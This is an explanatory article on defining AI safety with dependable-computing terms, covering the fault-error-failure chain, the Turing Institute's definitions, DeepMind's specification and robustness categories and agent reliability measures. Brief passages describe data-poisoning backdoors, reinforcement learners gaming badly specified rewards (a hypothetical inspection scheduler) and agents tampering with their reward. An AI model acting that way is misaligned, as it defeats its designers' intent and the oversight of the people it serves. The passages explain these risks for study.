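# Defining AI safety as dependable operation under changing conditions

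## The vocabulary of dependable computing

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and the people who work on it define "safe" in several ways. Under one family of definitions, an AI system is safe if it operates accurately, reliably, securely and robustly, and continues to do so when its surroundings change. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a definition of this kind in 2019. The terms in that definition are much older and belong to dependable computing, a branch of engineering concerned with when people can rely on the computers in aircraft, telephone networks or hospitals.

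The standard statement of dependable computing's vocabulary is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. It came out of a long argument over terms. Two professional bodies formed a joint committee on the subject in 1980, and a book in five languages followed in 1992. *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) explains that "reliability" had acquired a technical meaning much narrower than its everyday one, so part of the computing community adopted "dependability" for the everyday meaning.

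### Programs and trained models

The taxonomy developed around hardware and hand-written programs. A programmer works from a specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, and a tester can check the program against it. For payroll software, the specification contains the tax rates and rounding rules, so a tester with a calculator can work out any employee's correct pay and compare it with the program's output.

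Instead of writing such rules, developers of a machine-learning model choose a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. They also gather examples of the task, such as street photographs in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to those in the examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, describes a learned component's behaviour as determined by data, rather than by instructions as in a classical component.

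This leaves engineers without a complete specification. They can state how quickly a pedestrian detector must answer and in what format, but not which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. Delseny and colleagues tried to define "pedestrian" with a dictionary. Merriam-Webster has "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but "person" leads to "human", and each new definition depends on another word that needs defining. They acknowledge that any definition outside mathematics has this problem, but it is worse for machine learning because the gap between the concept (a human) and the input (an image) is so wide. They conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification, and sometimes as the only statement of the function.

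The gap was still open five years later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck" in machines with learned components, because their safety requirements are rarely complete and formally stated. It proposes having large general-purpose models draft requirements, which formal checks, tests and human reviewers would then vet.

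### System, function and service

In the 2004 taxonomy, a system is anything that interacts with other things, and those other things are its environment. Its function is what people intend it to do, as described in the functional specification. Its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user can be another machine. Each component of a system is itself a system. For example, a pedestrian detector delivers a service to the braking software, and both are components of a car, which delivers a service to its passengers.

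Avizienis and colleagues define service as correct when it implements the system's function. They deliberately judge correctness by what people intended the system to do rather than by its written specification.

### From fault to failure

A failure is an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Faults can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates them.

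The KITTI dataset shows how the chain might run in an AI system. Researchers use its street images to train and test vision software for self-driving cars. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had annotators search the images again for pedestrians, then asked eleven people at a time simple questions about each find, such as whether the object was a real human. In 1,497 images with 896 labelled pedestrians, they found 228 more with no label and another 156 whose boxes fitted badly. That count leaves out very small figures and regions that KITTI's makers had marked as unlabelled. Depending on how strict the rules are, the number of pedestrians without labels ranges from 42 to 683.

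Suppose a carmaker trains a detector on images like these. The missing labels are the fault, which people introduced without malice during development. Training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background, so it pushes the parameters towards low scores for similar figures, many of them small or half hidden. This has no effect on an empty road. But when someone steps out from between two parked cars, the detector computes a probability of, say, 0.2 that the region contains a person, where a sound detector would have computed 0.9. That wrong estimate is the error. If the detector reports only regions that score above 0.5, the error leads to a failure, because the detector doesn't report the person.

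The detector has failed, but the car has not yet. For the braking software, the detector's failure is a new external fault, and the chain starts again one level up. If a radar registers the pedestrian and the car brakes anyway, the error stops there. If no other component compensates for the miss, the car drives on and has itself failed. People could also disagree about where the chain begins. An investigator might blame the distorted parameters, the missing labels, or the hurried instructions given to the labellers. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" allow for this, since someone has to decide how far back to look.

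A follow-up study provides some evidence that bad labels lead to bad estimates. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image collections and scored existing detectors against both sets of labels. On KITTI, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 per cent. Detectors fine-tuned on the old KITTI labels did far worse against the new ones. RT-DETR-L's average precision, a measure that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a text prompt names, scored higher against the new labels. One would expect this pattern if the fine-tuned models had learned the omissions along with the objects. But it does not prove that they did, because many of the added objects stand in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled,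 and on Cityscapes, another street-scene collection, all six detectors scored higher against the fuller labels. Training the same detector twice, once on the old labels and once on the new, would be a cleaner test.

Many errors never become failures. The faulty part of the state may go unused, the system may overwrite it in time, or a spare component may compensate for it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2004 definitions to agents, language models that carry out tasks by operating software. In one recorded run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. One step later it recognised the mistake, then reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors in the recordings without outside help, but only 66 of 201 in one set of web tasks. They ran on models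 such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, so the proportions may be different today.

The taxonomy groups the engineer's remedies by what they do to faults. For the carmaker, fault prevention would mean giving the labellers better instructions, and fault removal would mean finding the missing labels and adding them. The radar is an example of fault tolerance, which keeps the service correct despite the faults that remain. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are left and what they are likely to do, and the spread from 42 to 683 shows how rough such an estimate can be.

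*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that fault, error and failure have no consistent meaning across standards. It follows an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. This reverses the 2004 order, in which a fault causes an error. Other writers on AI keep the 2004 order. For example, *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts poor training data as a fault and nonsensical text as a failure. In machine learning, "error" usually means the distance between what a model produces and what it should have produced, which Delseny and colleagues note is unrelated to the dependability term.

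### When the specification is wrong

Because correctness depends on the function, Avizienis and colleagues recognise two ways for a service to fail. It may not comply with the specification, or the specification may not describe the function adequately. A detector that ignores wheelchair users complies with the specification "a person going on foot" but still fails, because the specification is faulty. People often notice such a fault only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether a failure has occurred. Avizienis and colleagues acknowledge in their 2004 paper that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Strigini adds the case in which every component works as specified but the combination makes the system fail.

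Some such faults begin as sensible decisions. The taxonomy calls them deliberate faults without malice. They usually result from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. KITTI's unlabelled regions might become an example. Leaving distant crowds unlabelled is a reasonable way to save effort in a research benchmark, but it becomes a fault if a manufacturer takes the same labels as a description of what a car has to detect.

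An inadequate specification is especially hard to notice in a trained system. Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training, which the same people have usually labelled under the same rules as the training data. A detector that has learned to miss the pedestrians the labellers missed is not marked down on such a test. It may even score higher than a detector that reports them, because reporting a real but unlabelled person counts as a false alarm.

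### Dependability, safety and security

Avizienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They added the alternative because real systems fail, and people need a criterion for deciding whether a system that has failed is still dependable.

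The two definitions have different requirements. A system might go for years without an unacceptable failure through luck, though nobody had good grounds to expect this. As far as anyone could tell, it would meet the alternative definition, but it would not meet the original, which requires that trust in the system be justified. Trust alone needs no justification in this vocabulary. It means accepted dependence, which people may accept without thinking, or even unwillingly when they have no other option.

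A dependability specification also has to define "acceptable" by stating how often and how badly the service may fail, for which kinds of fault and in what environment of use. Customers can ask for too much. The planned replacement for the United States' air traffic control system began with a limit of three seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes. The project ended as a complete development failure that wasted 1.5 billion dollars, though it had other problems besides the outage limit.

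Dependability takes in five attributes. Confidentiality joins them when the subject is security.

| Attribute | Definition in the 2004 taxonomy | In the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | It is running when the car sets off |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It goes on detecting people for the whole journey |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences on users and the environment | Its mistakes kill or maim nobody |
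| Integrity | Absence of improper system alterations | Nothing corrupts its parameters |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Engineers can retrain it and install the new version |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | Its camera footage does not leak |

The list leaves out accuracy because correct service already includes it. Safety is one attribute among several, and it concerns what happens to people and their surroundings, whereas reliability concerns whether correct service continues. The taxonomy calls a failure catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or beyond comparison with it. It calls a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A car that stops at every shadow is unreliable but perhaps quite safe, at least on a quiet road. Avizienis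 and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other.

Security requires confidentiality, integrity and availability at the same time. The service must be available for authorised actions, and an alteration is improper if it is unauthorised. If an intruder had deleted the pedestrian labels on purpose, the fault would be malicious, but it would lead to failure through the same chain. An attack from outside also needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows the external fault to cause harm.

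### Dependability under change

Robustness has a minor place in the 2004 paper, as a secondary attribute meaning dependability with respect to external faults. Laprie took the idea further. In a lecture at a 2007 summer school, Laprie (2007), in *Resilience*, argued that large networked systems never stop evolving, and that the changes can themselves cause failures, for instance when an addition turns out to be incompatible with what was there before. His later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, give three definitions in one form:

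- Robustness is the persistence of dependability with respect to external faults.
- Survivability is the persistence of dependability in the presence of active faults.
- Resilience is the persistence of dependability when facing functional, environmental or technological changes.

A detector is robust if it still finds pedestrians despite interference on its camera feed. A car shows survivability if it stops in time even when a learned blind spot makes the detector miss a pedestrian. Resilience concerns slower and larger changes, which can be environmental (the city fills with electric scooters), technological (the manufacturer switches to another camera), or functional (the same detector must now find cyclists too).

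Laprie also sorts changes by how long they take, from seconds to years, and by whether they were foreseen. New versions are foreseen and new hardware platforms are foreseeable, while new types of threat may be neither. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was unforeseen. According to Dacier's *On the Resilience of the Dependability Framework*, it reached industrial controllers by copying itself onto removable drives, even though their network had no outside connection and most people would have thought this isolation perfectly secure.

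Laprie points out that the alternative definition of dependability also applies to resilience, so a system is resilient if its failures stay acceptably rare and mild while things change around it. Other engineers use "resilience" and "robustness" differently. Strigini observes that each community tends to use "resilience" for whatever is more flexible than its usual practice. Delseny and colleagues use "robustness" for a learned component's ability to keep working on inputs somewhat outside its normal range, and "resilience" for what the surrounding system needs when inputs go further outside that range and the component fails.

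## Safety defined as accurate, reliable, secure and robust operation

The Alan Turing Institute's definition comes from *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British civil servants who lead government departments and deliver their projects. Its section on safety explains terms and names dangers, and refers readers to their technical teams for the rest. The institute published the guide with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service as the official guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector.

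Leslie treats safety as the technical side of sustainability, one of the principles in a wider ethical framework, and writes, "A technically sustainable AI system is safe, accurate, reliable, secure, and robust." To make a system function safely, Leslie says, a team must prioritize accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. The finished system must work accurately and dependably, "in accordance with its designers' expectations", and keep doing so when it meets unexpected changes, anomalies and perturbations (disturbances of its inputs). Leslie considers this necessary because AI systems work in a world of "uncertainty, volatility, and flux", where a failure can harm people and undermine public trust.

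### The four objectives

Suppose a council trains a model to choose which rented homes its gas inspectors should visit. For each home, the model uses the boiler's age, its repair history and the tenants' complaints to mark the home "inspect" or "leave".

Leslie defines accuracy as the proportion of examples for which a model generates a correct output. If the council's model sorts 950 of 1,000 homes correctly, its accuracy is 95 per cent. Leslie sets no minimum. In some fields an established benchmark largely determines the accuracy required, and elsewhere a team can adjust it to the use. A team can also refine the measure. For example, the council might give a missed gas leak more weight than a wasted visit because it is more serious.

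Leslie describes a reliable system as one that "behaves exactly as its designers intended and anticipated" and adheres to the specifications "it was programmed to carry out". Leslie seems to treat these as the same thing, but the 2004 dependability taxonomy distinguishes what designers intend from what the specifications say. The word "programmed" also suits hand-written software better than a trained model.

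Security means protecting a system against attack. Leslie's account covers integrity, availability and confidentiality from the older taxonomy. For the council, security would mean that no landlord can alter the model, inspectors can always open their list of visits, and tenants' complaints do not leak.

A robust system "functions reliably and accurately under harsh conditions". Leslie's examples are interference by an adversary, mistakes by the people who deploy the system, and a learning system that pursues its goal in a skewed way.

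### How the objectives depend on one another

Taken literally, Leslie's definition of reliability already includes accuracy. A model with 95 per cent accuracy misjudges 50 homes in 1,000, which the council's developers did not intend, so it does not behave "exactly" as they intended. If they wrote the 95 per cent into the specification, the model could make these mistakes and still be reliable. But accuracy would then be part of the specification, so any reliable model would be accurate enough by definition.

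Robustness means staying accurate and reliable under worse conditions. A team can't test for it without first settling what counts as a correct output, and any flaw in that definition carries over to the test. If the council's records list a dangerous type of boiler as safe, a model trained on them may keep marking those homes "leave" through a hard winter, a sensor fault and an attempted attack. It would pass every robustness test that uses the same records.

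Security overlaps with the other objectives. If a landlord tampers with the inspection records before the council trains its model, security has failed because the data has lost its integrity. The model then wrongly marks that landlord's homes "leave", which makes it less accurate, and it also lacks robustness because an adversary was able to cause the error. A council that scored its system on each objective and added up the scores would count this incident three times. Confidentiality is more independent, since a model can leak tenants' records while sorting every home correctly.

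Requiring a system to meet its designers' expectations when something unexpected happens is also somewhat odd, because designers cannot have expected a particular response to something they never foresaw. They can still have a general expectation, for example that the model will pass any unfamiliar kind of heater to a human inspector. Leslie does not develop this idea, and it fits poorly with the definition of robustness, which requires accurate operation under harsh conditions rather than a sensible refusal.

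### The dangers Leslie lists

Leslie groups the dangers by pairs of objectives. Concept drift and brittleness threaten accuracy and reliability. Most models stop learning before release, so their parameters reflect past data. Concept drift occurs when new data differ enough that the model no longer fits them. (Leslie uses the term for any such change in the data. Many writers reserve it for a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.) For example, the council's model might have learned that new boilers are safe before a manufacturer starts selling some with a faulty valve. Brittleness is a weakness of the model itself. Leslie warns that the deep neural networks of 2019 may make serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations because they lack the common sense to judge whether something new matters.

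Under security and robustness, Leslie lists adversarial attacks, data poisoning and misdirected reinforcement learning. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it, for instance mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data and may leave a "backdoor", so that the model works normally until it receives an input the attacker has chosen. Leslie recommends filters that detect poisoned data but considers them insufficient, because so much data comes from uncontrolled sources such as social media. A team also has to maintain the quality of its data from beginning to end.

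Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designers have defined. Leslie worries that the system may find a way to earn the most reward that harms people. The guide suggests long simulations, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and a built-in way for people to override the system or shut it down.

This last danger doesn't fit well under robustness. Suppose the council has a reinforcement-learning system schedule its inspectors and rewards it for the number of homes they visit each day. The system learns to send them round blocks of small flats and never to the remote farmhouse with the oldest boiler. The fault is in the reward, since the conditions are ordinary and nobody has attacked the system. The scheduler is reliable under one of Leslie's two statements about reliability, because it follows the specification it received, but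 unreliable under the other, because it does not do what its designers intended.

### Parts, conditions or means

Leslie lists "safe" as one of five adjectives. Two paragraphs later, Leslie describes the other four qualities, accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, as objectives that a team pursues so that its system will function safely. These four might be parts of safety, necessary conditions for it, or means of achieving it. What the council has to check depends on which of these Leslie meant.

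If accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are the parts of safety, a system that has all four is safe, and the council doesn't need to check anything else. The word "safe" in the list of five is then redundant. Harm would also no longer be evidence that a system is unsafe. If a tenant died because of something the model did while it met all four objectives, the council would still have to call the model safe. And every loss of accuracy would be a loss of safety, even in a spam filter, which Leslie mentions elsewhere as a project that raises few ethical difficulties.

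If accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are necessary conditions for safety, a system that lacks any of them is unsafe, but a system with all four might be unsafe too. Safety would then require something more, which Leslie doesn't identify. The problem with this reading is that some inaccuracy is harmless. Suppose 20 homes in 1,000 have dangerous boilers and the model marks every home "inspect". It is wrong about 980 of them, but if the council has enough inspectors, they will find every dangerous boiler. One could reply that safety requires only enough accuracy for the use in question, and Leslie does let teams adjust the level. But to decide how much is enough, the council has to ask what harm the mistakes would do, and the four objectives don't define harm.

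If accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are means to safety, the council pursues them because they tend to prevent harm, and how well they do so is an empirical question. It may trade one against another or use other means, such as a carbon monoxide alarm in every home, which protects tenants even when the model is wrong. Here too the council needs a separate account of safety, because nobody can tell whether a means works without knowing what it is for. Leslie says little about this in the section on safety, beyond noting that failures may produce harmful outcomes and undermine public trust.

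Most of Leslie's wording suggests that accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are means to safety. Leslie asks teams to add testing and "adequate mechanisms of oversight and control" to these four objectives, which would be unnecessary if the four already made up safety. Leslie also writes that reliability can establish confidence in a system's safety, which makes reliability evidence of safety. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, separates the ideas more sharply by assigning accuracy and robustness to reliability rather than safety. It warns that a team which only makes mistakes rarer may neglect the mechanisms that stop a mistake from causing an accident.

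### The Turing Institute's later versions

Later documents from the same institute separate safety from reliability, but not consistently. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for the Department for Business and Trade, repeats most of Leslie's definitions but has separate entries for safety, security, robustness, reliability, and accuracy and performance. The safety entry says that safety "goes beyond the mere operational safety of the system" and includes the system's long-term use and effects. Yet an earlier passage, about a system for forecasting trade surpluses, uses the phrase "safety as reliability". The institute's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025), written for the Ministry of Justice, has the same five entries. It recommends involving users and other affected people in design and evaluation, because developers may overlook some safety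 problems.

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024), a workbook for civil servants published between these two, calls reliability, performance, robustness and security the "core components of AI Safety", which suggests that they are parts of safety. "Performance" has replaced accuracy, but the change is smaller than it looks, because Leslie's heading in 2019 was already "Accuracy and Performance Metrics", and the Alan Turing Institute still writes "accuracy and performance" on the workbook's web page. The broader word is useful because accuracy can be measured as the share of correct outputs for a model that sorts homes into two groups, but not for one that drafts letters to tenants, since many different letters would do. The workbook also requires models to be reproducible and interpretable, but does not list these as core components.

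### Robustness, assurance and specification

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts the problems differently in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, into robustness, assurance and specification. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that its human operators can easily analyse and understand it. Specification is about making its behaviour match the designer's intentions.

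The scheme began at the AI company DeepMind with two categories, robustness and specification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small simulated worlds in which an agent learns by earning reward. Each world also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which scores how well the agent meets the designers' real standard. A robustness problem occurs when the agent does badly even though the reward matches that standard. In a specification problem, the reward differs from the standard, so the agent can earn plenty of reward by doing things the designers don't want. The council's scheduler, which is rewarded for visits, has a specification problem.

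A year later, Ortega and Maini (2018) added assurance to the scheme. In the opening post of the *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, they presented specification, robustness and assurance as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". Dividing up a research field in this way does not commit them to the view that a system with all three properties is safe.

"Specification" covers the gap between what designers want and what they write down, which Leslie's account of reliability does not address. "Assurance" includes interpretability, which Leslie puts under transparency, although the 2019 guide also describes it as essential to checking that a system is safe. The scheme has no heading for security. Leike and colleagues treat adversaries as a problem of robustness, but a leak of tenants' records is hard to place under any of the headings. CSET also sets aside training operators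 and fitting AI into existing networks, while acknowledging that both deserve substantial attention.

CSET and Leslie define robustness differently. When the council's model refers a home with an unknown heater to an inspector, it is robust in CSET's sense because it stays within safe limits, but not in Leslie's because it has not sorted the home accurately. *Safety and Robustness*, an entry in the handbook of the European research network TAILOR, also defines robustness in terms of safety, as safety that persists under harsh conditions. Combining this with a four-part definition of safety would be circular, because each term would help to define the other.

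### Dependable AI in defence

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is the Ministry of Defence's principal policy on adopting AI. Dependability in this policy concerns how far a user can rely on "the safe, secure and correct operation of the system" in a given context. Safety therefore contributes to dependability, as in the 2004 taxonomy, whereas Leslie treats dependable operation as contributing to safety.

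A footnote in the policy also defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. This definition comes from a defence standard and does not mention accuracy or reliability. The armed forces need a separate definition because a missile's guidance software might be accurate, reliable, secure and robust, yet it is designed to help destroy things. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects, and says that commanders and developers should still show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage.

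One of the Ministry's ethical principles is reliability "in its broadest sense", which requires systems to be reliable, robust and secure. The policy adds resilience, meaning the ability to manage and recover from failure, and maintainability, meaning the ability to fix errors and update the software when its environment changes. A reliable system in the narrower sense need not be entirely predictable, as long as its behaviour achieves the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria". This would allow, for instance, a route planner to find a good road that nobody had thought of. The standard is therefore easier to meet than Leslie's, which requires a system to operate "exactly as its designers intended and anticipated".

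The Ministry considers a system robust if it responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design, which could mean stopping. The policy ties all this to an operational design domain, which describes the conditions the system was designed for. Nobody should expect an AI system to be reliable outside that domain, and errors remain possible even within it. Some systems can therefore tolerate some wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. On that view, the council should judge its model by whether inspectors reach the dangerous boilers in time, not by the share of homes it sorts correctly.

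| Source | What it names | What it omits or puts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Accuracy, reliability, security, robustness | No heading for badly chosen objectives; interpretability comes under transparency |
| Leslie and colleagues | Reliability, performance, robustness, security | Accuracy comes under performance; interpretability is a requirement but not a component |
| CSET, after Ortega and Maini | Robustness, assurance, specification | No heading for accuracy, security or the training of operators |
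| Ministry of Defence | Safe, secure and correct operation; reliability, robustness, security, resilience, maintainability | Accuracy comes under correct operation; human understanding is a separate principle |

### What safety researchers work on

Guides and policies show how institutions define safety, but researchers may be working on something else. To find out, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after discarding papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow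 use.

They sorted these papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted inputs, wrong labels and unusual cases. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes work on interpreting opaque models. Misspecified systems came third, followed by failures to enforce control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks and data that change over time. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, includes the papers on agents that tamper with their own reward and on threats to human existence.

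Much of this research addresses Leslie's objectives. Papers on noise, attacks and changing data are about robustness, security and accuracy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One, which they compare to reliability engineering, centred on accuracy, generalisation and resistance to noise. Another centred on attacks and defences. But none of the four objectives specifically covers monitoring or misspecification, the second and third largest groups of papers. These fit DeepMind's categories of assurance and specification better, partly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh based their own categories on DeepMind's.

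The review supports Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main point, that AI safety research is much broader than work on existential risk, though they don't dismiss that work. It is weaker evidence for the ranking of the groups by size. "Robust" was one of the three search words, and statisticians routinely use it for methods that tolerate noise, so one would expect a large group of papers on noise. "Accurate", "reliable" and "secure" were not search words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their method misses many preprints and all discussion on online forums, where some safety researchers do much of their debating. The review probably undercounts papers on misaligned agents, especially because the search ended in 2023, before most of the research on agents built from language models.

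## Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the easiest of Leslie's four objectives to quantify. Reliability is harder because it depends on how a system performs when it repeats the same task many times.

### Which errors, and what they cost

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The model flags 90 of the ill patients (true positives, TP) and misses 10 (false negatives, FN). Of the 900 healthy patients, it clears 810 (true negatives, TN) and wrongly flags 90 (false positives, FP). It classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 90 per cent.

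A model that labels every patient healthy, regardless of its input, is right about the 900 healthy patients and wrong about the 100 ill ones, so its accuracy is also 90 per cent.

| Measure | Formula | Diagnostic model | Calls everybody healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| Recall: share of ill patients it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity: share of healthy patients it clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
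| Precision: share of flagged patients who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | Undefined, since it flags nobody |

Half the people the diagnostic model flags are healthy, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one. The proportion is higher for rarer illnesses. If only 10 in 1,000 people were ill, the same recall and specificity would give 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 8 per cent. Accuracy would still be 90 per cent, while a model that called everybody healthy would have an accuracy of 99 per cent.

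Leslie's guide recommends using precision and recall to evaluate systems that detect rare diseases. It explains recall in the standard way, but describes precision as covering correct detections "both of frequent and of rare outcomes", which is closer to accuracy. A team that followed this wording literally would not see directly how many of its alarms were false.

Leslie's idea of weighting errors by their cost can be written as a formula. If a missed illness costs *m* and a false alarm costs *a*, then:

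Total cost = *m* × FN + *a* × FP

The diagnostic model makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms, while the model that calls everybody healthy makes 100 misses. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, the diagnostic model's errors total 590 units and the other model's total 5,000. If each counts as 1 unit, both totals are 100. The diagnostic model is therefore better exactly when a miss is worse than a false alarm. The test data don't show whether it is, so somebody has to decide how many needless biopsies are worth one tumour caught early.

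How cautious the model should be also depends on the harm each kind of error does. Many classifiers produce a probability of illness, *p*, and the hospital chooses the cut-off. If a false alarm does harm *a* and a miss does harm *m*, the average harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from flagging a patient and *p* × *m* from clearing them, so the hospital should flag whenever *p* is above *a* / (*a* + *m*). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 2 per cent. The hospital's patients would be better off with this cut-off than with a model that calls everybody healthy, even though it would flag many healthy people and its accuracy might well be lower.

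Some errors will remain wherever the cut-off is set. Leslie mentions unavoidable noise in the data. For example, if two patients have identical test results but only one is ill, a model given only those results must be wrong about one of them. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors fall mainly on one group of patients, which is a matter of fairness as well as measurement.

### Repeating the same task

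Engineers express reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time in stated conditions. For a machine that runs continuously, they often quote the mean time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of one every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of completing a ten-hour shift without a failure is *e*^(−10/1,000), or about 99 per cent.

For software that handles separate requests, reliability is measured over attempts rather than hours. It then means consistency, or whether a system that has succeeded at a task will succeed at it again. An average success rate does not show this. Two AI travel agents might each complete 90 per cent of bookings. One is steady and always fails on the same tenth of tasks, perhaps every booking that includes an infant, but always succeeds on the others. The other is erratic and has a one-in-ten chance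 of failing on any attempt at any task.

If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, the steady agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding every time, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The erratic agent's chance is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all *k* attempts succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. The erratic agent does better on pass@8, where it is almost certain to succeed, while the steady agent stays at 90 per cent.

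Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, prefer an agent like the steady one, because its owners can find the tasks it fails on and either fix the failures or stop giving it those tasks. This seems right when nobody checks each result. But if an easy check catches failures before they do damage, the erratic agent may be the better choice. A second attempt raises its success rate to 99 per cent, whereas the steady agent will fail on infants however often it tries. A second attempt is possible when code has to pass a test before release, but usually not when a refund has gone to the wrong customer.

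### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task five times. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other was part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Where the model allowed it, they also switched off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, which should have made the runs as alike as possible.

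An agent's score on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and its overall score is the average over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Given enough runs, the steady travel agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. Five runs are not really enough, because the measure then somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

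Every model had low consistency. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but a combined reliability score, which covered consistency, confidence and performance under altered conditions, improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA. Some of the variation on GAIA may come from changes in the live web pages the agents browsed.

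A high consistency score doesn't always mean that a model performs well. Some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem and switch between them.

One could object that consistency doesn't need to be measured separately because sufficiently capable models will be consistent anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but they think it hardly matters in practice, since current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep making harder tests. The objection is stronger for a fixed job. Under their formula, an agent with an average success rate of 95 per cent cannot score below 0.81 for consistency, and at 99 per cent the minimum is 0.96. An agent might therefore become consistent at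 changing airline bookings just by getting better at it, while remaining erratic on work at the edge of its ability. The study can't show how far this has gone, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the result by almost four percentage points.

### Long tasks

A small error rate can make failure likely when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To complete 90 per cent of such tasks, it would have to average no more than one mistake in about 950 steps.

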